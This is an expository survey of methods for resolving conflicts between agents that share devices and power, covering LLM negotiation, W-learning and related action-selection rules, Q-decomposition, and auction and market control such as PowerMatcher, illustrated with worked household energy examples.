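The heaters disagree only about how much power each of them gets. Two agents may also disagree about what a shared device should do, such as whether a battery should charge or discharge. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, by Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, gives a method for this that rewards flexibility. In each round k, every agent i proposes a list of settings xᵢₖ. A program then computes a compromise cₖ, which is a weighted average of the proposals:

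cₖ = Σᵢ wᵢₖ xᵢₖ / Σᵢ wᵢₖ

In the opening round, k = 0, every weight is 1. After that, an agent's weight depends on how far it has moved towards the previous compromise:

wᵢₖ = d(xᵢ₀, cₖ₋₁) / d(xᵢₖ, cₖ₋₁)

Here d is the straight-line distance between two lists of settings. An agent that has halved its distance from the previous compromise gets a weight of 2, and one that has not moved keeps a weight of 1.

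Suppose electricity is expensive this evening. A bill agent would have the home battery supply 6 kW and the car draw nothing. A reserve agent would leave the battery full and charge the car at 8 kW.

| | Power from the battery | Power to the car | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill agent, opening proposal | 6 kW | 0 kW | 1 |
| Reserve agent, opening proposal | 0 kW | 8 kW | 1 |
| First compromise | 3 kW | 4 kW | |
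| Bill agent, second proposal | 6 kW | 4 kW | 5/3 |
| Reserve agent, second proposal | 0 kW | 8 kW | 1 |
| Second compromise | 3.75 kW | 5.5 kW | |

Both opening proposals are 5 kW away from the first compromise, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. The bill agent then gives way on the car but not on the battery, which cuts its distance to 3 kW and gives it a weight of 5/3. The new battery setting is (5/3 × 6 + 1 × 0) ÷ (5/3 + 1) = 3.75 kW. The bill agent gains 0.75 kW on the battery and gives up 1.5 kW on the car. A plain average of the same two proposals would have left the battery at 3 kW and put the car at 6 kW.

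An agent gains nothing by conceding when only one setting is in dispute. Suppose the two agents disagree only about the battery, with opening proposals of 6 kW and 0 kW and a compromise of 3 kW. If the bill agent comes down to 4 kW, its weight rises to 3, and the new compromise is (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4, which is still 3 kW. The extra weight exactly cancels the concession for any two agents, provided that each stays on its own side of the compromise. The method rewards an agent for giving up something it cares little about to get more of something else, so it needs at least two settings to be of much use.

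An agent that moves very close to the compromise gets a very large weight, which can make the results unpredictable. If its proposal exactly matches the previous compromise, the weight becomes infinite and the negotiation ends. The researchers therefore instructed their agents to balance flexibility against their own objectives, and limited the negotiation to ten rounds.

### Three ways of negotiating on a power grid

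Poudel and colleagues tested the method on a simulated distribution grid, the local network that delivers electricity to homes and businesses, rather than in a home. They used only two agents, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the hour in question, the cost agent's objective favored running diesel generators and discharging the batteries, because electricity from outside was expensive. The resilience agent's objective favored saving diesel and charging the batteries in case of trouble.

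The researchers compared three modes over 20 trials. In bilateral negotiation, the agents exchanged offers directly. In the mediated mode, a third language model collected the proposals and suggested compromises. In the procedural mode, an ordinary program applied the two formulas. The success scores in the table run from 0 for an agent's worst outcome to 1 for its best.

| Mode | Cost agent's average success | Resilience agent's average success | Rounds to agree, in one trial |
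|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 0.67 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Mediated | 0.51 | 0.63 | 9 |
| Procedural | 0.63 | 0.56 | No agreement in 10 |
| Plain average of opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |

All three modes did at least slightly better for both agents than splitting the difference at the start. The two agents had different priorities, so they could trade. The cost agent, for example, gave up most of its diesel generation but insisted on the batteries.

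The round counts come from a single trial of each mode, so they are weak evidence of which mode is usually faster. In the negotiation that failed, the cost agent kept proposing to discharge the batteries, and the resilience agent kept proposing to charge them. In every round, each agent chose a flexibility factor, with 0 meaning no movement. The resilience agent cut its factor from 0.3 in the early rounds to 0.02 by the tenth, so it never moved from charging to discharging. The program then imposed the last weighted average. A home would need a similar fallback, because the battery needs an instruction on time whether or not the agents have agreed.

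Bilateral negotiation led to Pareto optimal outcomes, but these varied a lot between trials and tended to favour one agent over the other. The more structured modes gave steadier and more even results but were somewhat less efficient. The averages in the table do not show this evenness. The average gap between the two agents is smaller for bilateral negotiation than for mediation, presumably because bilateral outcomes favoured different agents in different trials and the differences partly cancelled out. Residents might reasonably prefer the steadier modes, because a home that handled two identical evenings differently would be hard to live with.

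Few tests of language models in homes have involved negotiation. In *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025), a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger each have their own agent, but a coordinator assigns the agents their work. According to *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026), this system found the cheapest schedule when it ran on one open model, while two others could handle single appliances but failed to coordinate all of them. The test used one day's prices and left out conflicts over the household's power limit.

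### Agreement without messages

Agents that can predict each other's choices may not need to negotiate. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested this with simulated robots that each had to reach a different goal on a grid. The robots exchanged their rankings of the goals once. If two chose the same goal, each used its own copy of the same language model to decide which robot should have it.

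In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Robot 1 is closer to G, but if it goes there, robot 2 needs 8 steps to reach H. If robot 2 takes G instead, both robots arrive within 5 steps. Both copies of the model assigned G to robot 2, so the robots avoided a clash without exchanging another message.

Across 8,511 conflicts, copies of the same model agreed at the first attempt more than 90% of the time for five of the seven models, with a high of 99.0%. The rates for the two Llama models were 70.7% and 60.6%. When the copies disagreed, the robots waited one step and tried once more, and a random draw settled any remaining disagreement. With every model, the robots finished an average of 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner than under a fixed rule that gave the goal to the robot with the lowest number.

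That fixed rule was easy to beat because it ignored the distances. All the robots had the same table of distances, so if each had run a short program that picked the best winner from the table, they would all have picked the same one, except in ties. The robots also shared one aim, to finish quickly as a team, and could measure everything in steps, whereas household devices start without a common unit.

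The form of the question probably helped too, because the robots had to do different things but only had to name the same winner. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models without that help. It had copies of 13 models play single-round games without messages, and told each copy only that the others were running the same model. Copies tended to do well when they had to choose the same action. When they had to choose different actions, several of the smaller models came close to the worst possible result, because identical reasoning led them to identical choices. The two commercial models in the study did much better in these two-player games, but the researchers left them out of the team games because of the cost. The team games had two teams of two or three agents. With three actions available, nearly all the remaining models did worse in the team games than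 the standard game-theoretic baseline for players who cannot coordinate.

Devices that share a limited power supply usually need to run at different times. Two identical car chargers might each predict that the other will start at six, and both wait until midnight. They would then overload the supply at midnight instead.

Chargers from different manufacturers might avoid that mistake, but they would be harder to coordinate when they need to match. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions where the only aim is to give the same answer as somebody else. Models from the same family matched each other substantially more often than mixed groups did, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. One model often produced elaborate arguments and then picked the first option on the list, even though the researchers had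 shuffled it. In a house with several brands of appliance, a single message setting which device goes first would be a safer way to reach agreement.

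## How competing goals choose a single action

When several objectives apply to one device, the device needs a rule for selecting a single action at every step. Chargers can take turns and heaters can share a limited supply, but a robot with dirt on its left and a fire on its right can't do either, because it moves in only one direction at a time.

Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, compared such rules on a simulated house robot that served as a security camera, a smoke alarm and an occasional vacuum cleaner. The house was a grid with randomly placed inner walls. People crossed it from door to door and left dirt, and fires started at random and grew. The robot had to follow strangers, stay out of the family's way, pick up dirt, put out fires by moving onto them, and return to its plug to recharge and empty its bag. At each step it moved to one of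 the eight neighbouring squares or stayed still.

A points system measured the robot's overall performance. The robot earned 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and 0.1 for reaching the plug. It lost 1 point for getting in the family's way, and smaller amounts at every step while a fire burned or a stranger went unwatched. Most of the designs gave each objective its own agent, so several agents shared one device.

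### How a learning agent rates its options

The agents used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with numerical rewards. The dirt agent, for example, received a reward when the robot picked up dirt and nothing otherwise. From experience, each agent estimates a Q-value, Q(x, a), for each action a in each situation x. The Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect if the robot takes that action now and the agent's own best actions afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because a reward that arrives n steps later is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Humphrys set γ to 0.6, so a reward of 1 two steps later adds 0.36.

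In Q-learning, a standard way of estimating these values, the robot takes action a in situation x, the agent receives a reward r, and the situation changes to y. The agent then moves its estimate of Q(x, a) part of the way towards

r + γ × max Q(y, b)

where the maximum is the highest Q-value of any action b in the new situation. The formula therefore assumes that the agent will also choose the next action. That is true when it has the robot to itself but often false when it shares.

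### Four rules and one small case

In Humphrys's smallest example, two agents must choose one of two actions. Suppose agent 1 looks for dirt and agent 2 watches strangers. Action 1 is to head straight for the dirt, and action 2 is to take a slight detour that keeps a stranger in view.

| Q-values | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (dirt) | 1.1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 (strangers) | 0 | 0.9 |

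The strongest-wish rule selects the action preferred by the agent with the highest single Q-value. Agent 1 has the highest, 1.1, so the robot heads straight for the dirt and loses sight of the stranger.

W-learning chooses the action preferred by the agent that would lose most if the robot ignored it. Agent 1 would lose only 0.1 on the detour, whereas agent 2 would lose 0.9 on the direct route, so the robot takes the detour. The two agents then get a total of 1.9, compared with 1.1 on the direct route.

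The largest-sum rule adds the agents' Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Here it also picks the detour, by 1.9 to 1.1. With more actions available, it can pick a compromise that no agent ranks first.

A learned switch is a separate learner that chooses which agent to follow in each situation. It learns from an overall score, such as the robot's points, so the table alone does not determine its choice. If the overall score were the two agents' total, a fully trained switch would follow agent 2.

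Under W-learning, the agents do not need to know what each other's actions mean, because they learn their losses from experience. Each agent i has a number Wᵢ(x) for each situation, and the robot obeys the agent with the highest one. Every other agent then moves its own number part of the way towards

Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ × max Qᵢ(y, b))

Here aᵢ is the action that agent i proposed. The first term is what the agent expected from that action, and the bracketed term is what it got instead. The winner's number stays the same. An agent expects no loss when its own action is chosen, so if the winner's number were updated too, it would fall towards zero and the winner would keep changing.

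Suppose both numbers start at zero, each update moves a number halfway to the latest loss, and the robot obeys agent 1 first. Agent 2 loses 0.9, so its number rises to 0.45, and agent 2 takes over the next time the same situation arises. From then on, agent 1 loses 0.1 each time. Its number rises towards 0.1 but never reaches 0.45, so agent 2 stays in control of that situation.

### Ten times the reward

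Multiplying all of agent 1's rewards by ten raises its Q-values to 11 and 10. If the agent were acting alone, it would behave as before, because it still ranks its actions in the same order.

| Rule | Original values | Agent 1's values times ten |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest wish | Action 1 (1.1 against 0.9) | Action 1 (11 against 0.9) |
| W-learning | Action 2 (a loss of 0.9 against 0.1) | Action 1 (a loss of 1 against 0.9) |
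| Largest sum | Action 2 (1.9 against 1.1) | Action 1 (11 against 10.9) |
| Learned switch | Depends on the overall score | Same as before |

Under both W-learning and the largest-sum rule, the robot no longer takes the detour, although the dirt and the stranger matter as much to the residents as before. The scale of an agent's rewards thus determines its influence. In *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, Humphrys gives an extreme case in which an agent for following walls has a reward of 1 and every other agent has 0.001. The robot would spend all its time standing still beside a wall.

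This is a practical problem if different companies write the agents, since nothing makes their scales match. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a simulated rabbit with one learner for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf learner's rewards by ten, the rabbit's score under the largest-sum rule fell. Their learned switch, Arbi-Q, did as well as before because it compares the results of obeying each learner and never uses the learners' own Q-values.

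However, the switch needs a reward of its own. Simpkins and Isbell gave it 1 for a step in which the rabbit ate, 0.5 for a safe step without food and 0 for meeting the wolf. Those values set in advance how much food is worth compared with safety, which the two learners could not determine between them.

Simpkins and Isbell also cite a proof that, when there are three or more actions, no rule can have all of these properties: it works for any set of learners, it chooses an action if they all rank it first, its choice between two actions does not depend on a third, the scale of a learner's values does not affect it, and no learner wins every time. Their solution is to accept the switch as a dictator.

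Designers can also try to correct a rule's mistakes by rescaling an agent's values. Raising agent 2's values by a quarter would make the strongest-wish rule take the detour, since 0.9 would become 1.125. In a doctoral thesis with the same title as the 1996 paper, Humphrys shows why this fails in general. Suppose the roles are reversed in another situation, so that agent 2 has values of 1.1 and 1 while agent 1 has 0 and 0.9. Action 2 is still the better choice, but now agent 2 should give way, and raising its values makes that even less likely. No single scale produces the detour in both situations.

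### One large loss against many small ones

W-learning and the largest-sum rule choose the same action in the small example but can choose different ones when there are more agents. In one of Humphrys's cases, one agent values action 1 at 10 and action 2 at 0, while six others each value action 1 at 3 and action 2 at 5. The sums are 28 and 30, so the largest-sum rule picks action 2 and the first agent gets nothing. W-learning picks action 1, because the first agent would lose 10 under action 2, while each of the others loses only 2 under action 1.

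Humphrys argues for W-learning here because such a large gap probably means the chance won't come again. For a house robot, it might be the last moment when the battery has enough charge to reach the plug. The sum of Q-values does include future rewards, but if each agent has estimated them as though it were in charge, the sum can understate the damage of shutting one agent out for good.

The thesis also describes a case where the sum rule does better. Four agents each have a different favourite action, worth 1 to them. Agent 4's favourite is also worth 0.99 to each of agents 1 and 2, but nothing to agent 3. The sum rule picks that action, for a total of 2.98. Under W-learning, agent 3 takes control because it would lose 1 from that action, and the other three get nothing. Humphrys thought such cases would be rare, because different agents usually face their crises at different times. That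 may not hold in a home, where a power cut, for instance, could be a crisis for several objectives at once.

### What the house robot scored

The table gives the best result Humphrys found for each method. It omits the largest-sum rule, which Humphrys described but did not test.

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One learner for all the goals | 6.285 |
| Hand-written hierarchy | 8.612 |
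| W-learning | 13.446 |
| Learned switch | 13.641 |
| W-learning, with losses learned from the full situation | 14.871 |
| Strongest wish | 15.313 |
| W-learning, with losses looked up directly | 18.212 |

The hand-written program dealt with people only when there was no fire, and with dirt only when there were neither fires nor people. It scored less than the methods that split the goals between agents, presumably because a robot on its way to a fire can often pick up some dirt as well. The single learner had to learn Q-values for nine actions in each of 1.2 million situations. A full table of these values was too big for the computer's memory, so small neural networks estimated them. The single learner's low score may therefore partly reflect the hardware and networks of 1996.

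The strongest-wish rule beat basic W-learning even though it gets the small example wrong. According to Humphrys, this is because such detours hardly ever came up. Nearly all the agents' goals involved moving in some direction, so if two moves were almost equally good for one agent, they usually pointed roughly the same way and were almost equally good for the other. In the table of Q-values, agent 2's 0 would be more like 0.8. Basic W-learning was also limited because each agent saw only part of the situation. The smoke agent had one number for smoke in a given direction, whether or not the dirt agent was about to move the robot the other way. The highest-scoring version avoided this because all the agents shared the same nine moves, so each could use its own Q-values to look up how much it would lose from another agent's move.

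These scores also depend on extensive tuning. For the strongest-wish rule and all the versions of W-learning, a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates so far) set the size of each agent's reward, scoring each set of rewards by the robot's overall points. The agents decided without reference to the overall goal, but Humphrys still had to write that goal down so that the search could set each agent's influence. The learned switch used the points directly, and its agents all had rewards of 1. The table therefore compares the best robots found under rules that were not all tuned in the same way.

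The resulting rewards do not match the goals' priorities. In the best set for basic W-learning, picking up dirt was worth 0.93 and putting out a fire 0.67, although the points system valued a fire five times as highly as dirt. The plug was worth only 0.01. Humphrys explains that another agent, which steered the robot towards open space, tended to do the plug agent's job. If a resident had set each reward by how much the goal mattered, the robot would have behaved differently and probably worse, so a ranking of residents' wishes is not enough to set the weights.

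The overall goal was also hard to write down. An early version of the points system gave 1 point for each arrival at the plug. The search found a robot that jumped in and out of the plug non-stop and averaged 29.590 points per 100 steps. Humphrys then cut the reward for reaching the plug to 0.1.

### A real robot with the opposite result

Surmeli and Gross (2002), in *Behavior Coordination for a Mobile Visuo-Motor System in an Augmented Real-World Environment*, tried several of these rules on a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot, in a maze with coloured patches of light on the floor. Its three tasks were to drive fast and straight without hitting anything, to find blue patches and to avoid red ones. The score was the average reward per step on all three tasks, summed over seven starting points.

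| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One learner for all the tasks | 6.6 |
| W-learning, with losses looked up directly | 2.3 |
| Largest sum | 1.9 |
| W-learning | 1.3 |
| W-learning, with losses learned from the full situation | −0.7 |

The single learner scored higher than every form of coordination, although scores varied widely between runs. Surmeli and Gross point out that it learned from the total reward, so it could do worse on one task to raise the total. It could also plan a sequence of moves that served several tasks in turn, and use everything the robot sensed as landmarks. The separate agents had fixed weights, although different weights worked better in different parts of the maze.

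The size of the problem may explain why the two studies differ. A single learner may be able to handle three tasks and a coarse camera image, but one could not handle 1.2 million situations, at least in 1996. If size is the reason, splitting the goals would suit a complicated home and a single learner would suit a simple one, but two robots are not much evidence for a general rule.

### Summing works if the agents expect to share

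*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) calls the largest-sum rule Q-decomposition. Each part of the system has its own rewards and reports a Q-value for every possible action, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the largest sum. Russell and Zimdars found that this leads to the best overall behaviour if the parts learn by a method called Sarsa, but not if they use Q-learning. Q-learning updates each part's Q-values using its highest Q-value at the next step, as if that part alone would choose the next action. Sarsa instead uses the Q-value of the action that the robot actually takes next, so each part learns what the joint behaviour is worth under its own rewards.

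An example from Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, shows the difference. In a household version, a cleaning robot has enough charge for one more trip. One agent receives a reward of 1 if the robot cleans the kitchen, and another receives 1 if it cleans the hall. The robot can also wait a step and choose again. With γ at 0.9, Q-learning gives these values:

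| Q-values | Wait | Kitchen | Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen agent | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Hall agent | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |

The robot waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it waits again, and it never cleans anything. Each agent's 0.9 would be right if that agent chose the next move, but only one of them can choose it. Breaking ties at random would not help, because waiting scores strictly higher than the other options.

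With Sarsa, the two agents' values for waiting fall towards zero as long as the robot keeps waiting, since no reward follows. Once the sum of these values drops below 1, the robot goes to one of the rooms, say the kitchen. From then on, waiting a step is worth 0.9 to the kitchen agent and nothing to the hall agent, and this total is less than the 1 for going straight away.

Laroche and colleagues call a situation like the endless wait an attractor. They prove that attractors cannot occur if no action is ever worse for any agent than losing a turn. Scheduling problems can meet this condition. For example, running the dishwasher may delay the laundry, but it does not undo any of it. A moving robot usually fails the condition, because each step towards the kitchen is a step away from the hall. Making agents short-sighted can also prevent attractors. If a robot can move in four directions and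 reverse any move, and no rewards are negative, a γ of one third or less rules attractors out. However, a reward three steps away then counts for less than 4% of its value.

The researchers tested this on Pac-Boy, a maze game with up to 75 pieces of fruit and two ghosts, using one agent for each possible fruit. With Q-learning and a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ at 0.4 it played almost perfectly, but it did badly once the researchers added random noise to the rewards, because distant fruit became impossible to detect. Agents that predicted the joint choice, much as Sarsa does, also played almost perfectly and coped far better with noise. In theory, this approach is sure to find the best behaviour only if every agent sees the whole situation, but it worked here even though each fruit agent saw only Pac-Boy's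 position and its own fruit.

A third option was to have each agent assume that all future moves would be random. This avoided attractors but made Pac-Boy avoid the fruit near the ghosts, since a random walk next to a ghost often runs into it.

Separate values can also help explain decisions. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues break a choice down into the trade-offs between types of reward. Their variant of Q-learning provably learns both the best joint behaviour and the correct separate values, so it avoids the assumption about who acts next that causes trouble in ordinary Q-learning. *Strategy Masking* (2025) also lets a user switch off some of the separate values when the system makes a decision. A resident could use something similar to make a robot ignore dirt during a party. If the switching happens only after training, though, the remaining values may still be based on the old behaviour.

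### A car charger with three goals

The software in a device that appears to have one goal, such as a car charger, may have to balance several. In *Multi-agent residential demand response based on load forecasting*, Dusparic, Harris and colleagues (2013) gave each charger in nine simulated homes up to three goals: to have enough charge for the next day's journey, to avoid overloading the transformer that served all nine homes, and to charge when demand and prices were low. Each charger used W-learning every 15 minutes to decide whether to charge.

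Combining the battery and transformer goals cut the evening peak from over 40 kW to 30 kW. The penalty for overloading the transformer was 500 points, the same as for a time step in which the battery gained no charge. This worked for journeys of 50 miles. For 70 or 80 miles, the night was too short, so a charger that avoided the peak altogether would have left the driver without enough charge.

The researchers then replaced the transformer goal with the price goal, which deducted only 50 points for charging at times of high demand. A charger preparing for an 80-mile trip now used the whole cheap period and then a few hours of the peak. Dusparic and colleagues attribute the difference to the penalty falling from 500 to 50, although the price goal also added a 24-hour forecast. When all nine cars had long journeys, they all charged during the peak, and the load on the transformer rose sharply.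 By choosing 50, the researchers had in effect put a driver's journey ahead of the neighbourhood's transformer.

Galvan, Harris and colleagues proposed a related method, Distributed W-learning, for running a clothes dryer and an electric car when electricity is cheapest. It extends W-learning so that devices can cooperate. Dusparic, Taylor and colleagues tested it on 90 simulated cars in *Residential demand response* (2017). The method moved much of the charging into the night but added some unnecessary charging at the peak. When other household demand came two hours later than in training and was 15% higher, the losses learned from past evenings were a poor guide, and the cars prolonged the peak and missed some of the low-demand hours that followed.

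### Bidding for control

Newer versions use larger neural networks. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic, 2024) applies a neural form of W-learning to a web server that had to respond quickly at low cost. W-learning gave slightly faster responses than two methods that learned from a single summed reward, but cost slightly more. Its average response time and average cost add up to 0.404, worse than the other methods' totals of 0.387 and 0.371. The differences are small compared with the variation in the results.

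In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026), the agents bid for control of a robot. The highest bidder chooses the robot's actions for a fixed number of steps, then the agents bid again. A bid reduces its agent's reward, because without a penalty all the agents learn to bid too high. In the "all-pay" version, the penalty applies to losing bidders as well. An agent's potential gain from bidding is the difference between having control and not having it, which is similar to the loss in W-learning.

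In the main test, a robot had to feed wandering cats before they disappeared. Its score was the number of cats fed minus the number missed.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Bidding, all agents pay | 72.5 |
| One learner, rewards weighted by urgency | 51.8 |
| Bidding, only the winner pays | 49.4 |
| Neural W-learning | −10.3 |
| One learner, three other reward designs | −14.2 to −51.6 |

The single learner did about as well as winner-pays bidding or far worse, depending on how the researchers combined its rewards. The result of a comparison between one learner and many agents can therefore depend on how carefully researchers design the single learner's reward. Bidding also shares W-learning's weakness in the case with four agents. Shabadi and Mallik note that the robot may go to one urgent cat in a far corner and miss a larger group elsewhere.

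Bidding does not remove the effect of reward scale either. Shabadi and Mallik prove that with three or more agents in the all-pay version, the agent with the most to gain, G₁, wins with probability 1 − G₂/(2G₁), where G₂ is the second-largest gain. If the dirt and stranger agents have gains of 0.1 and 0.9, and a third agent has almost nothing to gain, the stranger agent wins 94% of the time. Multiplying the dirt agent's rewards by ten lowers that to 45%.

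## Prices, auctions and payments between devices

Under several of the rules for choosing a single action, a designer can give an agent more influence by multiplying its rewards. If agents have to pay for what they get, multiplying the rewards still adds influence, but the agent also pays more. In market control, device agents buy a shared resource through an auctioneer, a program that collects bids and sets a price. The money often exists only as a number in the software.

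### How a price divides 9 kW

Each device agent sends the auctioneer a demand function, which lists how much power the device would take at each price. The auctioneer adds these functions together and looks for the clearing price, at which total demand matches the supply as closely as possible. Each device then takes the amount it listed for that price.

Suppose each device in the 9 kW home runs whenever the electricity for that hour costs less than the benefit of running then. The heat pump's benefit is €0.90 for 3 kWh, so its price limit is 30 cents per kWh. The limits are about 16.7 cents for the water heater, 10 cents for the dishwasher and 8.6 cents for the charger.

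| Price per kWh | Devices that would run | Total demand |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cents | All four | 15 kW |
| 9 cents | Heat pump, water heater, dishwasher | 8 kW |
| 12 cents | Heat pump, water heater | 6 kW |
| 20 cents | Heat pump | 3 kW |

A price of 9 cents leads to the €1.60 plan. The auctioneer finds this plan without comparing the sixteen combinations or having any information about tanks or batteries.

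Prices work less well when devices must run at full power or not at all. If charging now were worth €1.00, the charger would run only at prices up to about 14.3 cents. At 14 cents, the charger, heat pump and water heater would together use 13 kW, which is too much. At 15 cents, only the heat pump and water heater would run, because the dishwasher drops out at 10 cents. They would use 6 kW and provide €1.40 of value. The dishwasher would still fit, but any price low enough to turn it on would also turn on the charger.

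### Was it the market or the information?

In the mid-1990s, Bernardo Huberman and Scott Clearwater used an auction to distribute cooling in an office building. The Xerox patent *Auction-based control system for energy resource management in a building* (Clearwater, 1995) describes the basic method. Each room bids according to the gap between its actual and desired temperatures, and a central computer completes the sales. Huberman and Clearwater reported that their market outperformed conventional control.

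Ygge and Akkermans (1999), in *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, rebuilt this market in a simulation to find out why it worked. A hundred offices drew cold air from one pipe, and each could use at most half of the cooling that reached it. When cooling was scarce, offices near the inlet had enough while those at the far end ran short. Ygge and Akkermans measured success by how evenly deviations from the target temperatures were spread across the offices. They then removed parts of the market one at a time.

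| Version | Unevenness between offices |
|---|---|
| Independent controllers, one per office | At least ten times worse than the original market |
| Original market | – |
| Market with the money removed | Same as the original |
| Market with fixed bid prices as well | Same as the original |
| No auction, each office adjusts its own cooling | About ten times better than the original |
| Ordinary controllers that use building averages | About ten times better than the original |

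The money had almost no effect because it changed a central term in the bids by less than 0.01%. The offices did well because every agent knew the building's average temperature and average target before the auction began. The independent controllers did not have this information, so the original comparison favoured the market.

The large gain from removing the auction is partly an artefact of the measure, which ignores the average temperature. A building in which every office is 10 °C too hot can get a perfect score. Without an auction, the cooler offices could give up cooling that no other office took. Ygge and Akkermans called this a loophole and required their own market design to use all the available cooling.

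In that design, each agent knows only its own office's temperature and target. It works out how much extra cooling φ its office needs, and its utility for an actual change x is

−(x − φ)² + money

if all the offices respond to cooling in the same way. At a price p, the agent's best request is therefore φ − p/2. Suppose that three offices need changes of +3, +1 and −1 units. No extra cooling is available, so the changes must add up to zero, which happens at a price of 2. The offices then get +2, 0 and −2, exactly one unit less than each needed.

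One unit is also the average need of the three offices. A central controller that knew every temperature would subtract the same average, and Ygge and Akkermans proved that the two methods give identical results as long as no office reaches the limits of its cooling. Each agent gets from the price the information it would otherwise need from the other offices' sensors.

A market like this one would therefore not improve comfort in a household where a computer can already read every sensor. A market is more useful when appliances from different companies don't share their internal data, or when residents often add and remove devices. It also provides no benefit when there is no shortage. With unlimited cooling, the independent controllers kept an office within 0.06 °C of its target. *A Novel Architecture for Real-time Operation of Multi-Agent Based Coordination* (Hommelberg, van der Velde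 and colleagues, 2008) states the same principle for electricity, that without resource limits a market of devices behaves like a set of independent controllers.

### PowerMatcher outside the laboratory

*Multi-Agent Coordination in the Electricity Grid, from Concept towards Market Introduction* (Kok, 2010) describes PowerMatcher, a Dutch system that has run such markets across several buildings. Device agents send demand functions to intermediate agents, which add them up and pass the sums to an auctioneer. Doubling the number of devices adds only one more step of addition. An optional "objective agent" bids to serve an outside goal, such as protecting a transformer.

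A trial in 2006 used a market to connect a wind turbine, a heat and power plant, an emergency generator, a cold store and a heat pump. The market reduced the imbalance between planned and actual electricity by 40 to 43%. However, the cold store and heat pump were so small compared with the turbine that the researchers multiplied their size by a hundred in software.

The second trial, in May 2007, was closer to ordinary homes. Five households had heating units that each also generated about 1 kW of electricity. When the load on their shared transformer rose too high, the objective agent raised the price by bidding for more electricity, and the units in the homes that most needed heat started first. The units ran only when a home needed heat anyway, so comfort did not suffer. Peak load fell by 30%. With ordinary thermostats, the same units barely changed the peak because they ran at the wrong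 times. The month was unusually warm and the units heated only tap water, so the winter figure, a 50% reduction, comes from a simulation.

PowerMatching City, a later project, grew to 40 households with solar panels, hybrid heat pumps and smart appliances, according to *End user research in PowerMatching City II*. Flexiblepower's *PowerMatching city results* (2015) gives projected, not measured, net gains of up to €3.5 billion from the consumer market.

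These markets need a value for each device, but Kok shows that some devices do not have a clear one. A generator can bid its fuel and maintenance costs. A battery buys electricity to use or sell later, so what it should pay now depends on future prices, which its agent has to guess from past prices. Space heating and freezers are more like the battery, because a warm house or a cold freezer also stores energy. The €0.90 for the heat pump in the 9 kW home therefore depends partly on a forecast.

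### Auctions for one device's next action

Devices can also bid over what another device should do. *Auction-Based Actuator Conflict Resolution in IoT Multi-Applications* (Liang, 2014) gives the example of parents who watch television while their child falls asleep on the sofa. An entertainment program would keep the lights on and the sound at normal volume, while a childcare program would turn both off. If one program controls the lights and the other controls the television, neither the parents nor the child will be happy.

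In Liang's solution, each program bids on every possible action of every device, such as "lights dim" or "television quiet". The arbiter adds up the bids for each action, carries out the action with the highest sum and removes that device from the auction. The programs then bid again on the remaining devices, given the new situation. Once the lights are dim, for example, the childcare program may bid less on the television.

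The simulation had ten programs and six devices with six actions each. The actions had random effects on temperature, light, carbon dioxide and sound.

| Method | Share of the best possible total value |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 44.0% |
| Highest single bid controls the device | 84.2% |
| Bids summed for each action | 96.7% |
| Bids summed, and earlier decisions can change | 97.0% |

Summing the bids accounts for most of the improvement over choosing the highest single bid, because programs that prefer the same action can combine their bids. Letting the programs reopen earlier decisions adds little. The simulation used the same assumptions about each program's preferences and the same fixed effects as the arbiter, so the arbiter would probably do less well in a real home.

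In theory, a program could instead bid on whole combinations of actions. But six devices with six actions each have 46,656 combinations, and each additional device with six actions multiplies that number by six. Liang avoided such bids for this reason.

Although Liang calls this an auction, the winning programs pay nothing. The method is the largest-sum rule applied to one device at a time, so inflated bids win control. Liang assumes that every program bids truthfully.

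### A charger that reports €3.00

The same weakness appears in the 9 kW home if the arbiter relies on reported values and requires no payments. Suppose the charger reports a value of €3.00 instead of its true €0.60. Running the charger and dishwasher then appears to be worth €3.20, so the arbiter chooses that over the other plan. The residents get €0.80 of value instead of €1.60.

A manufacturer has a reason to write software that overstates its device's needs. A driver who finds the car half empty in the morning complains to the company that made the charger, while a resident who gets a cold shower is more likely to blame the water heater. The overstatement need not be deliberate, since a charger that always prepares for the longest possible journey will overstate the car's needs on most evenings.

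A clearing price does not reliably stop agents from misreporting their needs. In the market with three offices, the first office needs +3 units and gets +2. If money is worth nothing to its agent, the agent gains by overstating the need. Reporting +4.5 raises the average reported need to 1.5, and the office gets its full +3. If money does matter to the agent, it can gain by understating the need. Reporting +2 lowers the price from 2 to 1⅓, which saves the agent more on the payment than it loses in comfort.

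Kok assumes that devices bid honestly because many devices of similar size compete, so none can change the price much. A home with four appliances does not meet this condition. Ygge and Akkermans left the problem of misreporting for later work, but suggested that office workers who pay their real energy costs would usually lose money by doing it.

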